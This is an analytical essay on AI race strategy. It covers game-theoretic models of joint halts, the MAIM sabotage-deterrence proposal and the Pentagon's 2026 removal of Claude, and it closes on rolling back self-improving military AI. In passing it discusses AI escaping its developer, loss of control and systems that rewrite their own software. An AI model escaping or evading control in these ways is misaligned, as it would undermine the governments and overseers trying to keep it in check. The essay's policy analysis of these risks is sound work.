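Suppose instead that each racer brings its own risk, so that two of them run a risk of 2p. A joint race is then worth 4 − 48p, and halting is the better reply to a racing rival once p exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. Above that level a state should halt whatever its rival does. (Doubling slightly overstates the total if the two risks are independent. The exact figure, 2p − p², moves the threshold to one in six.)

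It is hard to say which version is more realistic. If the main danger is that a system escapes from its developer, a second project adds another chance of escape. If only the first project to reach superintelligence can cause the disaster, the number of racers matters less, except that competition may make the winner more careless. When a rival refuses to stop, the first version implies that a state should stop anyway, while the second implies that it should keep racing.

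In the version where the total risk stays at p, how much A must trust B before halting depends on p. If p is 20%, A should halt if it thinks B is at least 62% likely to halt. That minimum falls to 36% if p is 30% and rises to 87% if p is 15%. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that verification needn't be perfect, provided that governments think the danger is well above the threshold, but it would have to be very good if the danger is close to the threshold.

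### What rivals know about each other

States that race can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works safely, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is therefore as bad for the losers as a disaster.

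With n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. It gives up just enough safety to stay out of reach, so when its lead is narrow it gives up nearly all of it. For two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

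| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the danger is lowest when the teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, and Armstrong and his colleagues drew the surprising conclusion that information about capabilities increases the danger. But when there is less enmity, the teams are safer knowing each other's capabilities as well as their own than knowing only their own. This second comparison is more useful because a government usually knows more about its own programme than about its rival's.

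Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made Armstrong and his colleagues' model more realistic by adding luck, so that the leader no longer always wins. A state whose score is ahead by g wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mg)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% of the time if m is 10.

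Information about a rival then has two opposite effects. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, because the outcome is no longer in much doubt, but they cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so in most races public capabilities are safer than private ones. They give the atomic bomb as an example of harm caused by ignorance. The Americans put speed ahead of safety partly because they were uncertain about Germany's progress, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

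This is not very reassuring when applied to the United States and China. Americans commonly put their lead at about six months, and those most worried about losing it believe that a small lead could be decisive. In both models, openness about capabilities makes a race more dangerous under these conditions. The finding is not an argument against verifying a halt, because evidence that a rival has stopped is different from evidence that it is close behind. It does suggest that governments should be careful about publishing detailed comparisons of their progress before they have agreed to a halt.

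Later work looks at the state that is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the result stated in its title. By contrast, in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when rivals are moderately hostile, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If both findings carry over to real states, relations between the rivals matter as much as the size of the gap, and a leader that wants a cautious rival should avoid making it feel both threatened and hopelessly behind.

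Rivals that want to stop may still keep racing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models companies rather than states, finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, argues that self-interest could lead governments to a moratorium. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, just above the 13% and 14% thresholds calculated earlier. A government that thought the risk was 5% might well decide differently.

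### Who holds this view, and on what terms

The companies that build frontier models now make many of the same arguments. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow its own development, or stop it for a time, if its closest competitors did the same and others could verify it. That position is consistent with a trust dilemma. Such a pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. Someone would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

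None of that machinery existed when Anthropic made the offer, so the offer didn't require the company to give up anything at the time. Anthropic could pause alone, but says this would accomplish much less because it would mainly change which company was ahead. It is also more pessimistic than Katzke and Futerman about checking whether rivals have stopped. They think a superintelligence project would be extremely hard to hide, while Anthropic says training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

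September's calls for a slowdown went further, because they did not wait for a verification system. After Amodei published his essay on 12 September, the four largest American laboratories (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google) endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei proposed measures including independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*.

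The four endorsed a slower pace rather than a pause. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes this choice to fatalism in the industry. If someone will eventually build whatever is possible, an indefinite pause looks impractical, but a slower pace might still give people time to put safeguards in place. Martin says the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. But companies that would slow down once they had that assurance are in a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma.

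Their investors may disagree. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public offering, which is some evidence of sincerity.

These are also companies' promises about developing new models. A company can slow its own research, but it cannot commit the Pentagon to anything. Neither the June offer nor the reported September proposals would take a model away from an armed force that already uses it.

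### If governments disagree about the danger

The most serious objection is that the governments that would have to agree may think the danger is small. President Trump responded to the September calls by saying that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A government that puts p at 2% values racing alone at 9.4 and a joint halt at 6, so it is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

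One government that sees little danger is enough to prevent a joint halt. Suppose government A puts the probability of disaster at 20% and government B puts it at 2%, so B will race whatever A does. If a second racer adds no danger, A's best response is to race too, even though it thinks the race is a terrible idea. If each racer adds its own risk, A should halt, which leaves only B, the state that takes the danger less seriously, still racing. Anthropic similarly worries that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors" catch up.

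Defenders of a joint halt can reply that p covers more than rogue AI. A president who doubts that AI will escape human control may still believe that a nuclear-armed rival would attack to avoid defeat, or that a faction at home would misuse the technology. If war, loss of control and a coup each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14%, just above the threshold. But a limited war or a failed coup might do much less harm than the disaster in the calculation, so combining the risks this way probably makes the argument look stronger than it is.

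The threshold also depends on how bad the disaster is compared with losing. If both sides value the disaster at −D, a joint halt beats racing alone once p exceeds 4/(10 + D). A government that puts p at 2% would prefer the joint halt if it valued the disaster below −190, which is not absurd for human extinction. But a government that considers foreign domination as bad as extinction, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, would set D at 0, which raises its threshold to 40%. Few defence ministries would plan on the opposite view, which Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, took when the project's scientists discussed whether an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

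Another reply works even if governments disagree about p. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no state can be confident of winning, because nobody knows which methods will work, what rivals have stolen or how new weapons will perform in war. This is a good answer to a government that rejects a joint halt because it expects to dominate, but a weaker one to a government that races only because it fears losing, since uncertainty gives that government more to fear. The essay also acknowledges that planners, analysts, scientists and political leaders in the same country can read the same uncertainty differently, so even one state may not have a settled estimate of the danger.

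New evidence has not reliably brought estimates closer together, though it could. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed many people in the industry and helped prompt the September calls, but Trump and the Pentagon continued to favour speed. Beijing has published its own warnings about AI but still rejected a slowdown on American terms.

If the governments' estimates of the danger continue to differ, an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. Katzke and Futerman expect little need for enforcement because they assume both governments understand the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want strong enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. The government that puts p at 2% would prefer to keep the agreement only if sanctions reduced its payoff from breaking it by more than 3.4, over half the value of the joint halt.

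## The view that threats of sabotage can hold rivals back

States could punish a rival for breaking a halt by sabotaging its AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that powerful states would do this even without an agreement. They expect that if one state seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would disable its project, and that a state expecting this would have much less reason to seek such a lead. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

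MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a policy. Its inventors write in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expect it to become "the default regime", and they also want governments to make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the proposal blurs the two. A government could believe the forecast and still try to escape the standoff, for example by putting its data centres out of rivals' reach.

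### From detection to restraint

The process starts with spying, which governments already do. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier projects are easy to find and damage because they need enormous data centres and most AI companies have lax security. A government that detects a threatening project demands that its rival stop. If the rival refuses, the government moves up an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly harmful responses with a chance to back down at each step. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes a ladder that starts with covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. If both governments can foresee this, neither should start such a project.

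The clearest trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", which is recursive self-improvement in the narrow, fully autonomous sense. Anthropic's AI development had not met that definition in August 2026, and the chatbots and targeting software that armed forces already use would not meet it either.

Keeping the standoff stable takes unusual cooperation. Rivals would discuss their red lines, let each other verify what their data centres are doing, and build those data centres in remote places where an attack would kill few civilians. Each state would also avoid protecting its data centres too well, in effect leaving its most valuable research open to attack so that its rivals did not panic. Hendrycks and Khoja want this arrangement to last only for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification.

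### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The comparison with MAD makes the idea easy to grasp, but the two work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must see | Incoming missiles | The progress and purpose of a rival's research |
| What crosses the line | A nuclear attack | A project that the rival considers too dangerous |
| How certain the harm is | Almost certain, and devastating | Uncertain, and possibly only a delay |
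| Whether the target recovers | It can't undo the destruction, but its surviving weapons can strike back | It can rebuild and try again, and its rival can attack again |
| When the threatening state acts | After an attack | Before the rival finishes |

The difference in timing matters most. A nuclear state can wait in a crisis because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this. Suppose a first strike has probability π of disarming the enemy, which would win the attacker a prize worth V. The attacker loses D to retaliation if the strike fails, and loses I whether or not it succeeds. Attacking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than about 12 when the strike is 90% likely to succeed, but more than 910 when it is 10% likely.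 Almost no prize is therefore worth an attack when retaliation is nearly certain.

According to the same paper, a state that loses the race to AGI has no such protection, because the winner dominates it in every field. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers that disaster too. A state that believes this has to act early, because waiting is dangerous.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to strike first successfully. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM as a system of retaliation when it is one of preemption, which they compare to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. It therefore needs no surviving arsenal, and nobody has to know who carried out the sabotage. This is a fair answer to some of the objections, but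 it means MAIM lacks the surviving arsenal that allowed nuclear states to wait.

States may not need to act early if their nuclear weapons would still protect them against a superintelligence. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks the weapons would still protect them (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). No state could test a plan to disarm a nuclear rival in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly estimates that even an ingenious attack might leave dozens of warheads. But Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research institute, points out in the same collection as Fearon that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects its deterrent to fail could still attack.

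### Where the line is and who can see it

Rivals need to agree roughly on what would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, as well as MIRI, raise the problem of salami slicing, in which a state approaches the forbidden activity in steps too small to justify a response. For example, Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew between February and August 2026, and it is hard to say in which month a worried government in Beijing should have acted.

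Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But this threat might also deter attacks on American data centres. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar warning in the 2018 US nuclear posture review as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American project.

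Even a clear line is useless if nobody can see when a rival crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), notes that governments can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model built at unusually low cost. A government could also wrongly conclude that chips meant for an ordinary cloud service are the start of a bid for dominance. More spying would help, but the rival may not know whether the spies want to monitor its work or steal it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements such as neutron readings, but no comparable test can show in advance what harm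 an AI system might do.

The critics also disagree with MAIM's defenders about speed. MIRI thinks fully automated research could plausibly move too fast for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years between the start of such research and superintelligence. Anthropic's gradual progress in 2026 is consistent with the slower view, but it is weak evidence of what would happen once people no longer take part in the research, so a prudent government would want an earlier threshold for acting.

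MIRI would draw that line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. It objects to MAIM but not to force as such, and cites with approval a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium backed, if necessary, by airstrikes on rogue data centres. MIRI's version would be easier to monitor, but it would be an enforced pause on all advanced AI development. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to allow most development and stop only the most dangerous projects.

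### Would the threat be enough?

In an earlier RAND critique, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that the threat of sabotage adds little reason for a state to stop its programme. The state loses the programme whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it.

The government that puts the chance of disaster at 2% gains 3.4 by breaking a joint halt. Suppose sabotage works with probability q. If it works, both sides return to the halt, and the cheat is worse off by c because of wasted money and punishment. The government then gains on average by cheating if 3.4(1 − q) is greater than cq. If c is zero, it gains unless sabotage is certain to work. To deter cheating, sabotage must work more than 77% of the time if c is 1, and more than half the time if c is 3.4.

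RAND's objection is strongest when c is close to zero. A ruined project would waste billions of dollars, so c is probably not zero, and if sabotage worked 90% of the time, a c of 0.4 would be enough. But sabotage seems unlikely to work that often. MIRI points out that developers can restart from a saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either. War games are weak evidence about real sabotage, but these don't support the assumption that it would work.

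If sabotage often fails, deterrence has to rely more on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A state can punish only a rival it can identify, so the claim that MAIM doesn't need attribution no longer holds. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threats would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would spend money on protection instead of research and might avoid the riskiest methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but slowing a rival falls short of holding it back.

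### Escalation to war

Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each side would also study the other's research for signs of a breakthrough, and the RAND critique warns that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this could become a spiral in which a state attacks because it expects its rival to attack first. The United States and China already have other reasons to fight, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

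Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that MAIM's rules about warnings and escalation would reduce them. They concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They are right that the temptation to attack exists without MAIM. Katzke and Futerman also expect that temptation, and conclude that rivals should stop together. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats the same fear as a reason for the leader to limit itself.

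But a public doctrine could also make attacks more likely, by making them seem legitimate. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most governments regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. MAIM requires governments to change both views. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as officials come to understand the danger, and argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war. A commenter who defends MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay agrees that poor visibility and unreliable sabotage make it less stable than MAD, but considers both problems manageable while companies have few frontier data centres and weak security.

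### Protecting data centres instead

Several American proposals from 2026 take the opposite approach. Early in the year, Mazarr suggested that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while spreading out and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, and preparing to counter any AI-enabled weapons a rival develops. In July, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) called for a declared policy of sanctions and other penalties against states that steal or sabotage American AI, and described the lack of one as a significant gap.

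Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough gives one side control of everything. METR later estimated that progress has roughly doubled in speed, which makes this assumption less certain, although fast progress can still be gradual.

Protecting AI projects makes a surprise attack on them less tempting, but it also weakens any threat to sabotage a project that breaks a halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of a dangerous middle ground in which projects would be so resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage that MAIM would depend entirely on threatening to launch missiles at them.

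### What it offers a state that wants to halt

MAIM is attractive to a state that wants to pause because the state can stop training more capable models and still threaten a rival with its spies and cyber forces. Even sabotage that only delays the rival could be very useful if it gives the paused state time to restart. Withdrawal is harder to combine with MAIM, because a state that gave up models like the National Security Agency's copy of Mythos might lose some of its ability to enforce its threats.

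The threat also targets large development projects rather than AI already in service. Destroying a data centre would not remove copies of a finished model that an army runs elsewhere. A weapon that rewrote its own software on modest hardware might not need a data centre that rivals could threaten.

Without an agreement, threats of sabotage give a state good reasons to speed up its AI work and hide it. Mazarr notes that finishing early is a defence, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could block the attack. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a similar pressure to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before a rival does. Arnold expects states to conceal their progress and spread false information about it. Even a government that has paused may face sabotage if a nervous rival mistakes its idle data centres for a secret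 project.

The threat of sabotage makes more sense as a penalty for breaking an agreement. If rivals have agreed on what is forbidden and inspectors can check, a state that complies has less need to hide, and its rival is less likely to attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats will bring about such inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Fujimoto and Benz trace the nuclear arms control treaties to the instability that decades of competition had created, which gives the hope some support, although states racing towards self-improving AI may not have that long.

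## Can armed forces remove AI they already depend on?

An army that already runs AI would have to remove it itself, because sabotaging a data centre or agreeing to stop training new models would leave it in place. The best public evidence of how that might go is the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its systems in 2026, which took about seven months.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction on how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic dropped most restrictions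 but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not safe for either use, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

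Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and a six-month phase-out. A senior official had already told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", as quoted in Slashdot's *Pentagon Threatens Anthropic Punishment*.

American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran. Sources told The Washington Post that the military would do so until a replacement was ready, according to McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that just starting the transition in those operations would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine Corps seems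 to have found the change easier. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that a Marine colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

The deadline slipped twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April she issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved it to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) suggests that each level of command needed time to write its own instructions. The Air Force did not issue its order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May.

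Contractors were a bigger problem. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that many of the biggest military contractors received such an order from the Air Force, but were told within a month that they did not have to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official called the reversal temporary and said the department-wide order was absolute. One likely difficulty, according to Breaking Defense, is that software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought relies on Claude.

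The National Security Agency got permission to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, on an "experimental" basis, while the Pentagon continued to forbid Claude for intelligence analysis and writing code. Anthropic had announced Mythos barely two months after the ban, and a former official said that "panic set in" because the Pentagon had just barred itself from using what might be a very powerful cyberweapon. President Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security also made an exception for Mythos, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

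Official estimates of progress fell over time. In mid-August, officials said that close to 100% of the military systems that had used the government version of Claude had switched to something else. *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September* (Harici) reports that later that month Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael said "over 90%" of Anthropic's software was gone. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September he put the figure for classified systems at "about 90%". The officials may have been counting different things, so the percentages don't reliably show how much work was left.

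The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, according to a BBC report summarised on the South Korean site iNews24 in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The summary attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, but names only Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and with what officials told The New York Times in August. If Maven was among the systems that caused the delay, those officials were wrong about the most important one. But the summary gives no date for Maven's switch, so they may have been right.

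Two courts meanwhile disagreed about whether the designation was legal. Michael explained that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and each court considered one. On 27 August the district court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and it barred enforcement of the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, 17 former officials asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's DefenseScoop article of 21 October 2026. Neither ruling forced the Pentagon to take Claude back, because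 the district court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

The judges also disagreed about the danger of relying on a supplier. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the model was inside a national security system, and no technical means of enforcing its terms there. Anthropic therefore could not have switched Claude off, either to win the dispute or in an emergency.

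### Changing supplier is easier than giving up AI

The Pentagon removed Claude without having found it dangerous, so the case is weak evidence of how a defence ministry would behave if its own engineers warned that a model was unsafe. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. On 4 March, after the ban, Michael wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a contract.

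The armed forces also never had to manage without a frontier model. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers it allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. At the end of August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon was probably using more AI when it finished removing Claude than when it started.

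Sources disagree about how good the replacements were. Before the switch, Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) cited sources who said Grok was unlikely to be a like-for-like substitute. Michael said in September that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster", but he had written the memorandum justifying the designation and had good reason to praise the change. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, but mostly blamed the systems, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email.

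How hard an AI model is to remove depends more on its connections to other systems than on the model itself. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir says that swapping one model for another is simple, and the magazine says it takes minutes. Rebuilding everything around the model takes much longer. Staff have to disconnect each system separately, and the new model must pass security reviews before it can enter a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, says that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network "takes months and months and months".

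Claude was also not very deeply embedded. Kahn describes it as a chatbot that sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. The Pentagon now wants agents that carry out whole tasks, and these agents would need access to many more systems. If removing a chatbot took seven months, removing a network of agents could take much longer.

An orderly replacement took seven months, during a war and a political dispute. A ministry that feared an immediate disaster could cut a model off the same day and accept the disruption, but the Pentagon was not willing to accept much. Davies' March memo allowed exemptions for critical missions where "no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. This is a sensible rule for changing suppliers, but in a withdrawal for safety reasons it would exempt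 the systems that the armed forces depend on most.

Michael thinks the Pentagon's mistake was to rely on one model. Having several suppliers would help if one fell behind or produced a faulty update. Lockheed Martin, a contractor affected by the ban, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single language model. But having eight suppliers would not help if a halt covered all frontier models, or if their models all had the same fault.

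The case gives some support to the view that stopping means disarming, since the Pentagon gave up Claude where it had substitutes and kept Mythos where it apparently did not. But officials told Axios in March that Anthropic was a big reason the United States was probably 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defence. Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) warned that replacing the technology could help Beijing. The administration went ahead anyway, over two clauses in a contract. A government willing to risk part of its lead over a contract dispute could presumably risk it for safety too, if it took the danger seriously enough.

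### The Patriot in 2003

An earlier case comes closer to a halt for safety reasons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces used the Patriot, an air-defence system that could identify and rank targets and, in automatic mode, fire unless the crew intervened. On 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

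Between the two incidents, commanders tried to restrict the system by keeping launchers on standby so that a battery could not fire by itself, according to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). But the battery in the second incident still had its automatic mode on. When a false missile track appeared, the crew made the launchers ready in case they were needed, and the system fired before anyone had decided to shoot. The restriction blocked only one step in an automatic process, so it was safe only as long as the crew remembered that the system could fire once the launchers were ready.

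The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published its findings in 2005. It found fault with the equipment used to tell friend from foe, the crews' poor picture of the airspace, and the largely automatic operating procedures. Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but over Iraq there were many coalition aircraft and few enemy missiles. The board recommended more control by the operators. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, later argued that technical fixes were not enough and that crews needed much better training to supervise the system. The Army kept the Patriot, which is still in service.

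So a military can return at least some decisions from a machine to people during a war. This was easier in 2003 because the Patriot already had trained crews and a mode that required human approval, so the Army did not have to invent a way of working without the automation. The Iraqi air force also stayed on the ground, so a crew that hesitated before firing at an aircraft was unlikely to let an enemy through. Against China, which has a large modern air force, the same hesitation could let enemy aircraft through. The Patriot's software also did not change from day to day, so commanders at least knew what they were restricting.

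### What self-improvement would add

Rolling back a system that improves itself, or that AI keeps improving, would be harder than either case. People who work with such a system lose practice at working without it. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in Iran, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. If one analyst needs two days to prepare a target without AI, a force would need 2,000 analysts to keep up that pace. If it had moved most of them to other jobs, it would have to strike far fewer targets until it trained replacements. Regular exercises without AI would preserve the skills, but under Hegseth's January strategy those exercises face a funding review.

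Even a rollback to an older model takes some relearning. Every model fails in its own way, according to Scientific American, and users learn by trial and error which answers to check twice. After a switch, they keep looking for the previous model's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. Kahn worries that people may be slightly more likely to trust the machine too much during this period. Staff who joined recently may never have used the older version. This happens more often when new versions arrive faster.

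Removing an AI model does not remove the software it has already written. The district court noted that contractors supply the government with products that include Claude and with products they created using it. The remaining code hardly matters in a dispute over contract terms, but it matters a great deal if the military withdraws the model because engineers no longer trust it. They would have to inspect or replace that code. Anthropic's own staff already cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it, so the quickest way to check it might be to use another AI.

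A rollback also needs a working older version that someone has tested recently. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon's traditional approach of testing a system once and then using it indefinitely fails for models that constantly change. The department has added suppliers without a matching increase in the staff and facilities for evaluating them. The June presidential memorandum called for reliable and controllable AI but did not name a responsible office or fund the work.

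Suppose a new version arrives every month, a full test takes three months, and testers can handle one version at a time. They would test four of the year's twelve versions, and the newest version to have passed would always be between three and six months old. A military that went back to it would give up between half and all of the six-month lead over China that American experts commonly claim. If progress accelerates, each month given up would mean a larger loss of capability. The tested version may also no longer work with the surrounding software, which engineers will have updated for newer models.

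Engineers may also not know how far back to go. If version 5 wrote the code and some of the training data for version 6, a fault in version 5 may have passed into version 6. Engineers who noticed the fault only in version 6 and restored version 5 would still have it. If a system learns in the field, copies that learn separately will diverge. A hundred drones could end up with a hundred different versions, each needing its own saved copy.

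Withdrawing AI is more dangerous when a force faces rivals. A force that goes back to an older model has to defend it against attackers using newer ones, which are much better at finding flaws in software. The rival may also have had months to study the older model, particularly if it was on public sale. Rules that require an off switch on weapons would not solve this problem, because a force may be able to switch a system off and still be unable to fight well without it.

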